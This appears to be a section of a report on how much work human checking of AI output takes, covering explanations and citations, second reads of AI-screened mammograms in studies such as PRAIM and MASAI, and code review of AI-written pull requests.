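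This may be adequate for estimating how many people raised each theme, where a few misplaced responses hardly matter. It gives less assurance that Consult didn't overlook an unusual but important argument, because someone would have to read the responses to find one.

### Whether explanations, citations and highlights help

Having the AI show its evidence or explain its answer could reduce the work of checking, but in early experiments, people who saw explanations accepted wrong answers about as often as people who didn't.

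In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In five experiments, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations made little difference in easy mazes, which people could solve anyway. In hard mazes, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easy to check. They also accepted fewer when more money was at stake. On this account, many earlier explanations failed to reduce overreliance because checking them took nearly as much effort as doing the task.

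Explanations work unusually well for mazes because anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall, but a fluent paragraph can sound equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong. Si and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to check factual claims. Those who read AI explanations were faster than those who used search results and about as accurate overall, but they tended to follow the explanation when it was wrong, so they should have spent some of the time they saved on checking.

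Sources seem to be better than explanations at keeping people from relying on incorrect answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. But *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding et al., 2025) found that citations increased people's trust even when the citations were random, though trust was lower among people who checked them. A citation saves the checker a search only if the checker reads the source, and it doesn't help them find what the answer left out.

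Highlighting doubtful passages has had mixed results. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared professional translators who edited without highlights to others who saw one of three kinds. Automatic methods produced two of them, and the third marked words that several other professionals had already changed. No kind made editing consistently faster, not even the one based on human corrections. With highlights, two-thirds of the translators were up to twice as slow on biomedical texts as their own speed without them, and two-thirds were up to three times as fast on social media posts.

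Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors, such as altered numbers and negated statements, and translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of them than those without. But most of the translators with highlights thought they hadn't helped, and some ignored them and checked every sentence. Highlights may cause false rejections. Translators into Italian edited more than twice as much text when they had highlights, though translators into Dutch edited a third less.

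A simpler aid, a grade of A, B or C for each sentence, looked more promising in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. The students' time fell by a quarter, from 1.27 to 0.95 seconds per word. But they all worked without the grades first and with them a week later, so practice could account for some or all of the improvement.

### How the costs compare

The table shows checking time as a share of the time needed to do the work unaided. Several entries include time spent on corrections, so they overstate how long checking takes.

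| Work | What the time covers | Share of unaided time | Measured or estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval professional tasks | Grading finished work | 27% | Review measured; unaided time reported by experts |
| Translation into Finnish, European Commission | Sentences left unchanged | 34% | Measured |
| Translation into French, older system | Sentences left unchanged | About half | Measured |
| Revision of post-edited translations (Terribile) | Second check, with corrections | 15–17% | Estimated from measured speeds |
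| Clinical notes, simulated visits (Murray and colleagues) | All work after the visit, with corrections | 60% | Calculated from measured times |
| Clinical notes, real visits (Tan and colleagues) | All computer time, with corrections | 85% | Measured |
| Emergency notes | Reading the draft only | 18–22% | Estimated from reading and typing speeds |
| Legal memo | Reading cited cases, without or with a repeated search | 25% or 75% | Invented example |
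| Consult | Expert checks, not of every response | Under 3% | Checking time reported; unaided time assumed |

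## Second reads of mammograms that AI marks as normal

Breast screening has unusually good records of how people re-check AI output that is nearly always right. Screening services log each decision, often time the readings, and later learn which women had cancer, so researchers can estimate how much work the checking took and what it found.

A screening scan usually consists of four X-ray images, or mammograms, two of each breast. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every scan independently, which is called double reading. If either finds it suspicious, the scan usually goes to a consensus conference, where the two readers and often a senior colleague decide together. Some services use arbitration instead, and some of those arbitrate only when the readers disagree. The service then either gives the woman the all-clear or recalls her for further tests, such as an ultrasound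 scan or a biopsy. Most women who are recalled do not have cancer.

AI can enter this process in three main ways. It can replace one of the two readers, sort scans so that low-risk ones get one human reader or none, or add another read after the radiologists finish. Just showing radiologists the AI's marks while they read saves little or no time. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes one test in which readers were slightly more accurate with AI but took 149 seconds per case, compared with 146 without it.

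*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies, most of them simulations on old data, covering about a million scans. Using AI to sort scans cut the number of initial human reads by 44–70% and recalls by 11%, with no measurable drop in cancers detected. Replacing a human reader with AI also preserved detection, but its effect on recalls varied, and the researchers warn that it may just move work to arbitration.

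### The German PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who attended screening at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Software from the Berlin company Vara had two functions. It tagged scans as "normal" if it classified them as highly unsuspicious, and radiologists could see this tag in their worklist before opening the scan. It also had a "safety net" for scans it classified as highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these scans normal, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

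Each of the 119 radiologists chose for each scan whether to use Vara's AI viewer or their usual viewer, which showed no AI results. A scan belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used Vara's viewer, which put 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group.

Some radiologists used this freedom to read the tagged scans in Vara's viewer and then switch to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's lacked useful functions such as zooming all four images together. As a result, the control group had more than its share of suspicious scans. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, using who read each scan and whether the AI had tagged it, and gave the most weight to scans that could easily have ended up in either group. After the correction, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group,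 a difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about the same share of women in each group, 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

The safety net showed radiologists 2,233 alerts, of which they accepted 1,077. Cancer was found in 204 of the women whose alerts were accepted, accounting for 12% of all cancers found in the AI group.

In the AI group, the AI tagged 154,891 scans (59.4%) as normal, and radiologists still read all of them. They sent 8,032 to consensus review and recalled 1,905 women, 20 of whom had cancer, or about one cancer for every 7,700 tagged scans.

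### The time it took to find 20 cancers

Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged scan. At that speed, one reader would need about 1,680 hours to read all 154,891 scans, and two would need about 3,360. Two readers found 20 cancers between them, which works out to about 168 hours per cancer. Counting only one reader's time would give 84 hours, but one reader would probably have found fewer cancers.

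Scans without the tag took 67 seconds on average. The table compares scans with and without the tag in the AI group, counting one read of each.

| | Tagged normal | Not tagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 154,891 | 105,848 |
| Hours to read each scan once | 1,680 | 1,970 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 9,698 |
| Cancers confirmed | 20 | 1,659 |
| Reading hours per cancer | 84 | 1.2 |
| Recalls per cancer | 95 | 5.8 |

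Tagged scans therefore took about 46% of reading time and yielded 1.2% of the cancers. Readers found about 70 times as many cancers per hour in untagged scans as in tagged ones.

Re-checking also takes time for consensus decisions and recalls. Nearly all of the 8,032 tagged scans that went to consensus were false rejections, since the AI was right that they showed no cancer. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026), a study of Norwegian breast centres, allows 12.5 minutes of radiologists' time for each consensus decision and an hour for each recall. At those rates, the tagged scans in PRAIM would have required another 1,670 hours for consensus and 1,905 for recalls. That brings the total to about 6,900 hours, or nearly 350 per cancer, and only half of it is reading. However, the Norwegian allowance for consensus is deliberately generous,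 at more than twice the measured time.

These estimates depend on several assumptions. Eisemann and colleagues could time readings only in Vara's viewer. For more than half of the AI group, one of the two radiologists used the usual viewer, didn't see the tag and may well have read more slowly, so doubling the time for one read could underestimate the total. But the median reading time for a tagged scan was 16 seconds. A minority of long readings, some of which may have included interruptions, raised the mean to 39 seconds. Hovda and colleagues found readings of up to 4 hours and 47 minutes in the Norwegian records, and excluding those over ten minutes lowered their mean from 48 to 41 seconds. Some of the PRAIM researchers work for Vara, which also monitored the AI during the study. The team has published the data, so others can repeat the analysis.

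The count of 20 also leaves out any cancer that the AI and both radiologists missed. Such cancers are diagnosed later, either between screening rounds (interval cancers) or at the next screening, and Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have that follow-up data. German screening found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If the same was true of the AI group, screening missed cancer in roughly 700 women. If a tenth of those cancers were in scans the AI had tagged as normal, the AI was wrong about 90 times rather than 20, and the radiologists' detection probability was only about 0.2.

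Cancers missed by both the AI and the human readers make the AI's "normal" tag less trustworthy, but they don't justify reading the tagged scans, since reading them didn't find those cancers. A programme that stopped reading these scans would miss only the 20 additional cancers that the readers found.

Dropping these second reads might miss more cancers if radiologists read tagged scans as carefully as other scans. The AI also assessed the control group's scans, but radiologists didn't see its results. It tagged 107,164 of those scans as normal, and radiologists found 25 cancers among them, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36. Seeing the tag may have made them less careful, but the numbers are small and radiologists partly chose the groups, so it's hard to be sure.

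### If nobody had read the tagged scans

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if women whose mammograms the AI tagged as normal had had no reading, consensus conference or recall. Cancer detection in the AI group would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6% higher. Recalls would have been 15.0% lower than in the control group, and consensus conferences 19.4% lower.

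In the simulated programme, the safety net for suspicious scans improved detection by more than enough to make up for the 20 cancers lost by leaving scans unread. A programme could keep the safety net and still read every scan, so the relevant comparison is between 17.6% and 16.7%. For every 100,000 women screened, double reading the tagged scans took about 1,290 hours, found about eight cancers and led to 730 recalls.

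Eisemann and colleagues describe the simulation as a 56.7% cut in reading workload, because the AI tagged that share of all scans in the study. The time saved would be smaller, about 46% in the AI group, because tagged scans are quicker to read.

If an hour of a radiologist's time costs €100, finding each of the 20 cancers costs about €17,000 in reading, or €35,000 with consensus and recalls. By the break-even rule, the reading is worthwhile if finding the cancer now rather than later is worth more than that. It could be, because health services often pay tens of thousands of euros for one extra year of healthy life, and finding a cancer two years earlier might sometimes gain a woman several. But some of the 20 may have been slow-growing and no more dangerous at the next screening, and Eisemann and colleagues don't give their stages. The calculation also leaves out the 1,885 women whom the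 programme recalled because of a tagged scan and who turned out not to have cancer, about 60 of them after a biopsy.

The case for having radiologists read scans that AI marks as normal looks weaker if the service is short of radiologists rather than money. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs. If 168 hours of reading could find several cancers elsewhere, and the service would actually use the time that way, then using those hours to find one cancer among the scans marked as normal would lead to more deaths.

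### Reading most scans once

Unlike PRAIM, the Swedish MASAI trial was randomised. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,915 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read scans that scored 10, and one read the rest, about 90% of the total. The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans with the highest scores.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports the final results. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. Another 82 and 93 women respectively had an interval cancer in the next two years. ecancer presents this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial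 had set out to show that the rate was not more than 20% higher, and it did. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was clearly better with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

*Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the 44% reduction in reading workload comes from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. The figure counts reads rather than hours. Reading 90% of scans once and the other 10% twice takes 110 reads per 100 women instead of 200, a 45% reduction. The scans that still get two reads are the most suspicious, so the reduction in reading time is probably somewhat smaller.

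MASAI is good evidence that a programme with AI can drop the second human read of most scans. It can't show how many cancers that second read would have found, because radiologists in the AI group also had the AI's marks to help them. It also gives no direct evidence on leaving scans unread by radiologists, since a radiologist read every one. Its first author, Jessie Gommers, told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists with AI.

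### Replacing a reader moves work to arbitration

If the AI acts as the second reader for every scan, the number of human reads nearly halves, but people have to arbitrate when it disagrees with the first reader. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, modelled this for Google's AI system using the scans of 115,973 women from five British screening services. Reads before arbitration fell 46%, from 249,916 to 133,943, while arbitration reads rose 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408.

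Kelly and colleagues counted each arbitration as five reads, based on an earlier study that timed an arbitration at 132 seconds and a read at 25. By that measure, the human-only system takes as much reader time as 288,616 reads, and the system with AI takes as much as 195,983, which is 32% less. Extra arbitration offset a fifth of the time saved on first and second reads. The work may also fall to different people, because some services let radiographers do ordinary reads but not arbitration.

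The model also predicted that detection would rise by about 18–20%, but it didn't account for how people would arbitrate. Warren and colleagues tested this in a companion study, in which 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it from two of the services. Replacing a reader with AI raised the number of arbitrations by 142% at the service that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the one that arbitrates every suspected cancer. Warren and colleagues report a 40% reduction in reading time, though their counts give about 34% if each arbitration takes as long as five reads.

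Most of the predicted gain in detection disappeared. Final sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, and the number of cancers detected didn't differ significantly. Both percentages are low because they count cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later. The arbiters had overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or were diagnosed with it within that period. The AI's recommendation to recall these women was right, so these were false rejections, and they were much more harmful than an unnecessary consensus conference. Some were understandable, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was recorded. An arbiter who sees healthy tissue at the marked spot has good reason to reject the recommendation.

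### Using the time for an extra read

In the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, senior readers re-checked a different group of scans, those for which the AI had recommended a recall and the radiologists had decided against one. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) had an AI system assess the scans of 10,889 women while radiologists double-read them as usual, without seeing its results. Two or three senior readers then reviewed each of the 1,345 scans in this group. They recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found.

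Of these reviews, 63% took no more than 30 seconds, and very few took more than two minutes. Even if every review took the longest time in its recorded range and involved three readers, the total would be about 54 hours, or five hours per cancer. Double reading of the tagged scans in PRAIM took 168 hours per cancer. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes an earlier project with a similar yield of 24 more cancers for 70 more recalls.

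A programme that read fewer low-risk scans could use some of the time saved to review scans that the AI flags as suspicious and radiologists don't. GEMINI's main workflow did both. A radiologist would read every scan, and a second would read it only if the first or the AI flagged it. The extra reviews of scans flagged only by the AI would continue. With this workflow, cancer detection rose by 10.4%, recalls hardly changed and the number of human reads fell by 31%.

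Only the extra reviews took place, and de Vries and colleagues simulated the rest. The 31% saving also assumes that one person does each extra review. With two people the saving is 25%, and with three it is 19%, so the study's own procedure would save 19–25%. The AI could not process about one scan in ten, for example because the woman had a non-standard set of images, and these scans would still need two human readers. Several of the authors worked for the companies behind the AI, although the companies had no access to the workspace where the researchers analysed the data.

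Results from routine use are similar. In Denmark, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 scans after AI was introduced, while reading workload fell by 33.5%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

### The saving in a radiologist's week

Cutting screen-reading by a third or a half would save only a small part of breast radiologists' time, because they spend most of their week on other work. Hovda and colleagues collected figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway, where radiologists double-read 247,122 scans in 2024. At an assumed one minute per read, this took the equivalent of 6.5 full-time posts out of 70.7, or 9% of the radiologists' work. Replacing one reader with AI would halve that to 4.5%, saving each radiologist about an hour and a half in a 35-hour week.

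Even this saving may be an overestimate, because Hovda and colleagues rounded the mean reading time of 41 seconds up to a minute to avoid underestimating the work. At 41 seconds, the saving is closer to an hour a week.

Additional recalls could easily cancel out the 3.3 posts saved on reading. Recalls already take 6.2 posts, nearly as much as reading. If AI raised the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, recalls would take 10.8 posts, an increase larger than the saving. On the same assumptions, a recall rate of about 4.8% would cancel out the saving.

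Leaving low-risk scans unread might save more time because it also removes false alarms. If Norway cut reading time by 46%, consensus by 19% and recalls by 15%, as the German PRAIM figures suggest, it would save about 4.5 posts, or a little over two hours per radiologist per week. The German results may not carry over to Norway, but the comparison shows that avoiding false alarms can matter about as much as avoiding reads. It also suggests that using AI only to reduce screen-reading won't solve a shortage of breast radiologists. Hovda and colleagues conclude that AI's main benefit may be finding more cancers.

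### Leaving low-risk scans to AI alone

A Spanish trial, AITIC, has tested this more directly. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports its results for 31,301 women screened in Córdoba between 2022 and 2024. The researchers evaluated every scan with both standard double reading and an AI approach. In the AI approach, scans that the AI rated low-risk counted as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. This approach needed 63.6% fewer reads and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. But it also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, whereas the rate fell in the PRAIM simulation. The rise came from ordinary mammograms, and recalls were stable for tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional mammogram.

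*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), published by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the AI, reports 11 missed cancers with the AI approach and 54 with standard reading. Those counts imply 43 extra cancers found, but the detection rates imply only about 31, and the company doesn't explain the difference. It also says that in 91% of the cases the AI approach missed, only one of the two standard readers had noticed the cancer. If this holds elsewhere, giving low-risk scans one human read instead of two would miss about half of the few cancers they contain, so single reading may not find more cancers per read than double reading.

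The numerical case for leaving these scans to AI is fairly strong. Reading them finds very few cancers, causes many false alarms and takes up nearly half of reading time. Human readers also miss many cancers, so having them read every scan does not make a programme safe. In both PRAIM and AITIC, AI support on the other scans found more cancers than the programme would have missed by leaving the low-risk ones unread.

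A programme with enough radiologists could avoid this trade by using the AI support and still reading every scan. The result also depends on where the programme sets the threshold. Sossavi and colleagues include a Swedish simulation in which the AI ruled out about half of all tomosynthesis scans, and detection fell from 8.60 to 8.19 per 1,000. That is a loss of nearly 5% of the cancers detected, far more than in PRAIM, and there was no safety net to offset it.

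A safe threshold may also become unsafe over time. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI in the background at two London services in 2023, with thresholds based on scans from around 2016, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall. The first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. New X-ray machines probably contributed to the difference. This error was easy to notice because it produced too many recalls. If the AI had instead marked more cancers as normal, and nobody was reading those scans, the service might not have found out until women came back with symptoms.

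Reading every scan also isn't a very good way for a single centre to notice that the AI has started missing more cancers. An average Norwegian centre screens about 15,400 women a year. At PRAIM's rates, its radiologists would find about one cancer a year among the scans the AI tagged as normal. If the AI became twice as likely to tag a cancer as normal, they might find two, and they couldn't tell that increase from chance. A national programme could notice much sooner by pooling its results.

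New versions of the software also change the error rate, often for the better. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1%. Interval cancers showed no improvement, as both versions gave their highest score to about 45% of them. The update therefore helped mainly with cancers that radiologists could already see.

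Letting AI read every scan alone has much less support than leaving only low-risk scans to it. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* describes a model in which screening by AI alone missed 85 cancers instead of 144, but it produced 4,097 false positives and cost 1.35 million Singapore dollars more than standard double reading. Having AI assist radiologists was better value.

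Current rules mostly call for human readers. European guidelines recommend double reading, and a binding national guideline requires two independent radiologists in Germany's programme. The NHS programme requires two human readers, and Kelly and colleagues point out that even replacing one of them with AI would need a rule change. Hovda and colleagues think that European guidelines and the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight currently allow AI to replace one reader at most, though they think the Act might eventually permit AI to read low-risk scans alone. Expert opinion has moved further towards accepting AI-supported reading. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, took the MASAI results as confirming that AI-supported reading has a role in the future of screening. The software used in both MASAI and AITIC is approved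 in Europe and the United States only as an aid to a physician who is reading the scan, and ScreenPoint says that neither approval covers leaving scans unread.

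## Human review of AI-written code

Programmers send back a good deal of the AI-written code they review, whereas radiologists almost always agree with the AI about mammograms it marked normal. Programmers also review code for reasons that don't apply to mammography. The amount of AI-written code is growing fast. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that AI agents started more than 40% of the pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March.

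### What a reviewer does with a pull request

A developer usually changes a program in a separate copy of the code, then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review the change before it enters the shared codebase. The author or a software tool chooses one or more reviewers. Each reviewer must work out what the author was trying to do, whether the code does it, and what else in the program it might break. The reviewer comments on particular lines, the author answers or revises the code, and this continues until someone merges or closes the pull request.

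Besides finding bugs, code review spreads knowledge of the code, keeps the team aware of what is changing, and gives someone a chance to object to the design. A reviewer may reject working code because it duplicates an existing function, or because it ties together two parts of the program that the team wants to keep separate. Rejecting code for these reasons is not a false rejection, even though the code would have run correctly.

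Reviewers may be better at these other jobs than at catching bugs. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, cites research at Microsoft in which most review comments concerned style, small improvements and questions about intent. Another Microsoft study concluded that reviews seldom catch deep logic errors and are mainly useful for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable. Review also takes 10–15% of developers' working hours at large organisations.

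Approving a correct pull request without changes counts as a confirming check, but the reviewer also learns how the new code works, which helps if they later have to repair it. Anyone who values review only by the bugs it finds will therefore overestimate how much of it is wasted.

AI seems to be changing what developers get out of code review. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Of the 322 who answered questions about how their reviewing had changed, 71% said it had shifted towards design and intent, and 62% said it felt less like mentoring. Half said it had become less useful for learning new ways to code. They were divided on whether it had become less useful for understanding the codebase (43% agreed and 38% disagreed).

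### The Harvard study of firms that adopted coding agents

The largest study of how AI affects code review is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). They used records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The records combine GitHub activity, tasks in the project-tracking program Jira, calendars, personnel data and the use of AI coding tools. Chen and Stratton distinguish AI assistants, which suggest code as a developer works, from agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

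Firms adopted these tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the change at a firm that had just adopted one with the change over the same months at firms that adopted later or never. If pull requests rose by 30% at the adopters and by 10% elsewhere, they would attribute roughly the difference to the tool. This works only if the adopters would have changed in the same way as the other firms without the tool. A firm that bought agents because it was about to start a big project would break that assumption. The economists argue that security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with growth.

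The August 2026 version covers 718 firms. Assistants had small effects, but after firms adopted agents, they added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. Finished work did not rise significantly, whether measured in Jira tasks (which count as resolved once the code is in use) or in whole projects. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The tasks don't seem to have become bigger either, based on a machine-learning estimate of how long each would take an engineer.

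Review times rose, more changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) quotes a junior engineer on a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes. The senior engineer could look at the junior's work about once a week, however quickly the junior produced it.

Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November with a different sample and five more months of data. The software writer Woodruff reports the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), and *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), from the podcast Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same sample size. The table lists the two versions separately.

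| After firms adopted agents | August version | November update, as reported by Woodruff |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the sample | 718 | 655 |
| Period | January 2021 to March 2026 | January 2021 to August 2026 |
| Lines of code | 30% more | 44% more |
| Pull requests | 23% more | 35.7% more |
| Resolved Jira tasks | No significant change | 13.7% more, borderline |
| Review time | Longer | 56.1% longer from submission to approval |

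The November estimate for resolved tasks is above the upper limit of the August version's estimate. Better agents or the change in the sample could explain the difference. Even in the November results, finished work grew by less than a third as much as code.

### How much of the extra review is overhead

Much of the time before a pull request is approved is spent waiting, so a 56% increase in approval time doesn't necessarily mean 56% more work. In the November update, the wait for a reviewer to start grew by 59.9%. Reviews took 58.5% longer once started, but this may include time the reviewer spent waiting for the author to make changes.

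Woodruff also estimates labour, which is closer to the cost of re-checking. Review work rose by 43.4%, while coding work fell by 22.7%. If the rise in review work and the 35.7% increase in pull requests both describe a firm's totals, reviewers did only about 6% more work per pull request, and most of the extra review labour came from the greater number of pull requests.

Much of this extra work was not overhead, because reviewers found more to correct. The number of changes requested per pull request nearly doubled, according to Pipeline Mag, whose article is an AI-generated summary of the August version. If reviewers used to send back 20 of every 100 pull requests, they approved 80 unchanged. With agents, the firm has 123 pull requests for every 100 it had before. If the share sent back doubles to 40%, reviewers return 49 and approve 74 unchanged, so they do fewer reviews that only confirm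 the code than before. If the share rises from 10% to 20% instead, unchanged approvals go from 90 to 98, and those 8 are only about a third of the 23 extra reviews.

Some of the extra requests may not reflect real faults. Pipeline Mag points out that firms may have tightened their approval rules after outages, and a stricter reviewer will ask for more changes to the same code. Sending code back also means someone has to check the revised version, most of which is probably correct by then.

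Agents may also make it slower to confirm that correct code is correct. Newman and colleagues asked developers whether various problems had become more or less common since AI-assisted coding arrived. More developers said that authors being unable to explain or justify a change had become more common (49%) than less common (26%). The same was true of extra time spent understanding poorly explained pull requests (42% to 25%). Reviewers spend that extra time even when the code turns out to be fine.

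Reviewers used to save time by reading less closely when an author's code usually worked, but that record is weak evidence about a change that an agent wrote and the author may not have read. One interviewee said every pull request now needs "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code". If most of the code is right, this adds a lot of re-checking of correct work.

Reviewers took longer and left 38.6% more comments per change, which suggests that they weren't approving the extra code without really reading it. Woodruff had written that most teams did this, but withdrew the claim after reading the November update. Bug reports per developer showed no significant change. Since pull requests rose by 35.7%, reported bugs per pull request may have fallen by about a quarter.

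That is fairly good evidence against the idea that most firms in the sample rubber-stamp AI-written code. It is weaker evidence that the code is safe. Jira bug reports don't measure outages, some bugs take a long time to surface, and unused code generates no complaints. Firms that pay for engineering analytics may also be more disciplined than most, as Woodruff notes. And an average can hide teams that have given up on careful review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said they did so less often.

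### Code written and software released

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap between code and finished software among individual developers. They used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. They used the previous year so that the comparison group would not be full of people already using AI privately.

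The increase in output from AI coding tools shrinks at each step towards a finished product. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code as they would have without them. They saved 2.8 times as many separate changes and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, but published only 1.3 times as many releases, the numbered versions that people can install.

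These effects are much larger than the Harvard ones partly because Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, including engineers who rarely used the tools. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work, because AI can write long programs where short ones would work.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How far one can replace the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. A value of zero would mean that extra code is useless without a matching increase in human effort. For a single stage that starts with equal amounts of code and effort and gives them equal weight, output is

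Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code, H is human effort, and the exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Both start at 1, so output starts at 1 too. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are just for illustration, but they show why faster coding soon stops helping if people can't do the later steps any faster.

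Review is only one of those later steps. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly lists product decisions, design reviews, testing, compliance and release procedures as other bottlenecks, so review accounts for only part of the gap between code and releases. But the article also reports that Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said in June 2026 that verification, code review and security had replaced coding as her team's bottlenecks.

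Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. More new apps were appearing overall, but their total use in the first three months after release had not risen in any of the four. Some of the extra software may have been poor, or people may not have found it yet. If few people want the extra software, reviewing it faster wouldn't achieve much.

### The check before the pull request

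AI-written code often goes through two human checks, because the developer who submits it is supposed to read it before asking anyone else to. The trial by Becker and colleagues in early 2025 covers the first check. Its developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or roughly 11 minutes of an average two-hour task, and they rejected most of the suggestions.

The low acceptance rate partly reflects the setting. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and each project had strict standards and about 1.1 million lines of code. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Fortune that even when the AI's output was useful, most of the developers had to spend a lot of time making it fit the project.

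Better agents have probably raised the acceptance rate since then, but the time developers spend reading the agents' work has become harder to measure. In METR's follow-up experiment, developers recorded how long whole tasks took. Some ran several agents at once or did other work while waiting for one to finish, and METR considers their records unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers also said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore can't show whether this reading now takes more or less of a developer's day than it did in 2025.

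If the author skips this check, the reviewer has to do it with less knowledge of the task. Some reviewers told Newman and colleagues that the author passed review comments to an agent and returned whatever it produced. One described trying to coach the agent through the author, which took more and more time and left the author with no responsibility.

This may be common mainly among people who review a lot. The interviewees were mostly senior developers with heavy review loads, while the survey went to a random sample of people who had recently commented on code. In the survey, 31% said authors ignoring their comments had become less common, and 24% said it had become more common. Even so, when Newman and colleagues asked developers which changes to their teams' working practices had helped most, the most common answer was expecting authors to review their own work before submitting it.

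### Whether AI reviewers reduce the load

Another remedy is to have AI review the code. Of the 2,590 respondents at the company that Newman and colleagues studied, 82% had used AI for reviewing, and most of those used it at least half the time. Among those asked about the effects, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster.

People who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't, and frequent users reported no less difficulty than occasional ones. Of all respondents, 56% said keeping up had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier.

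AI reviewers may save time even if the developers who use them have more trouble keeping up, because developers with the most to review have the best reason to try them. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviewing could fill an eight-hour day. If AI cut that person's reviewing to five hours, they might still have more trouble keeping up than a colleague who never had more than two hours of it. A fair test would give an AI reviewer to randomly chosen teams, then compare them with the other teams on time spent reviewing and the number of defects that reach users.

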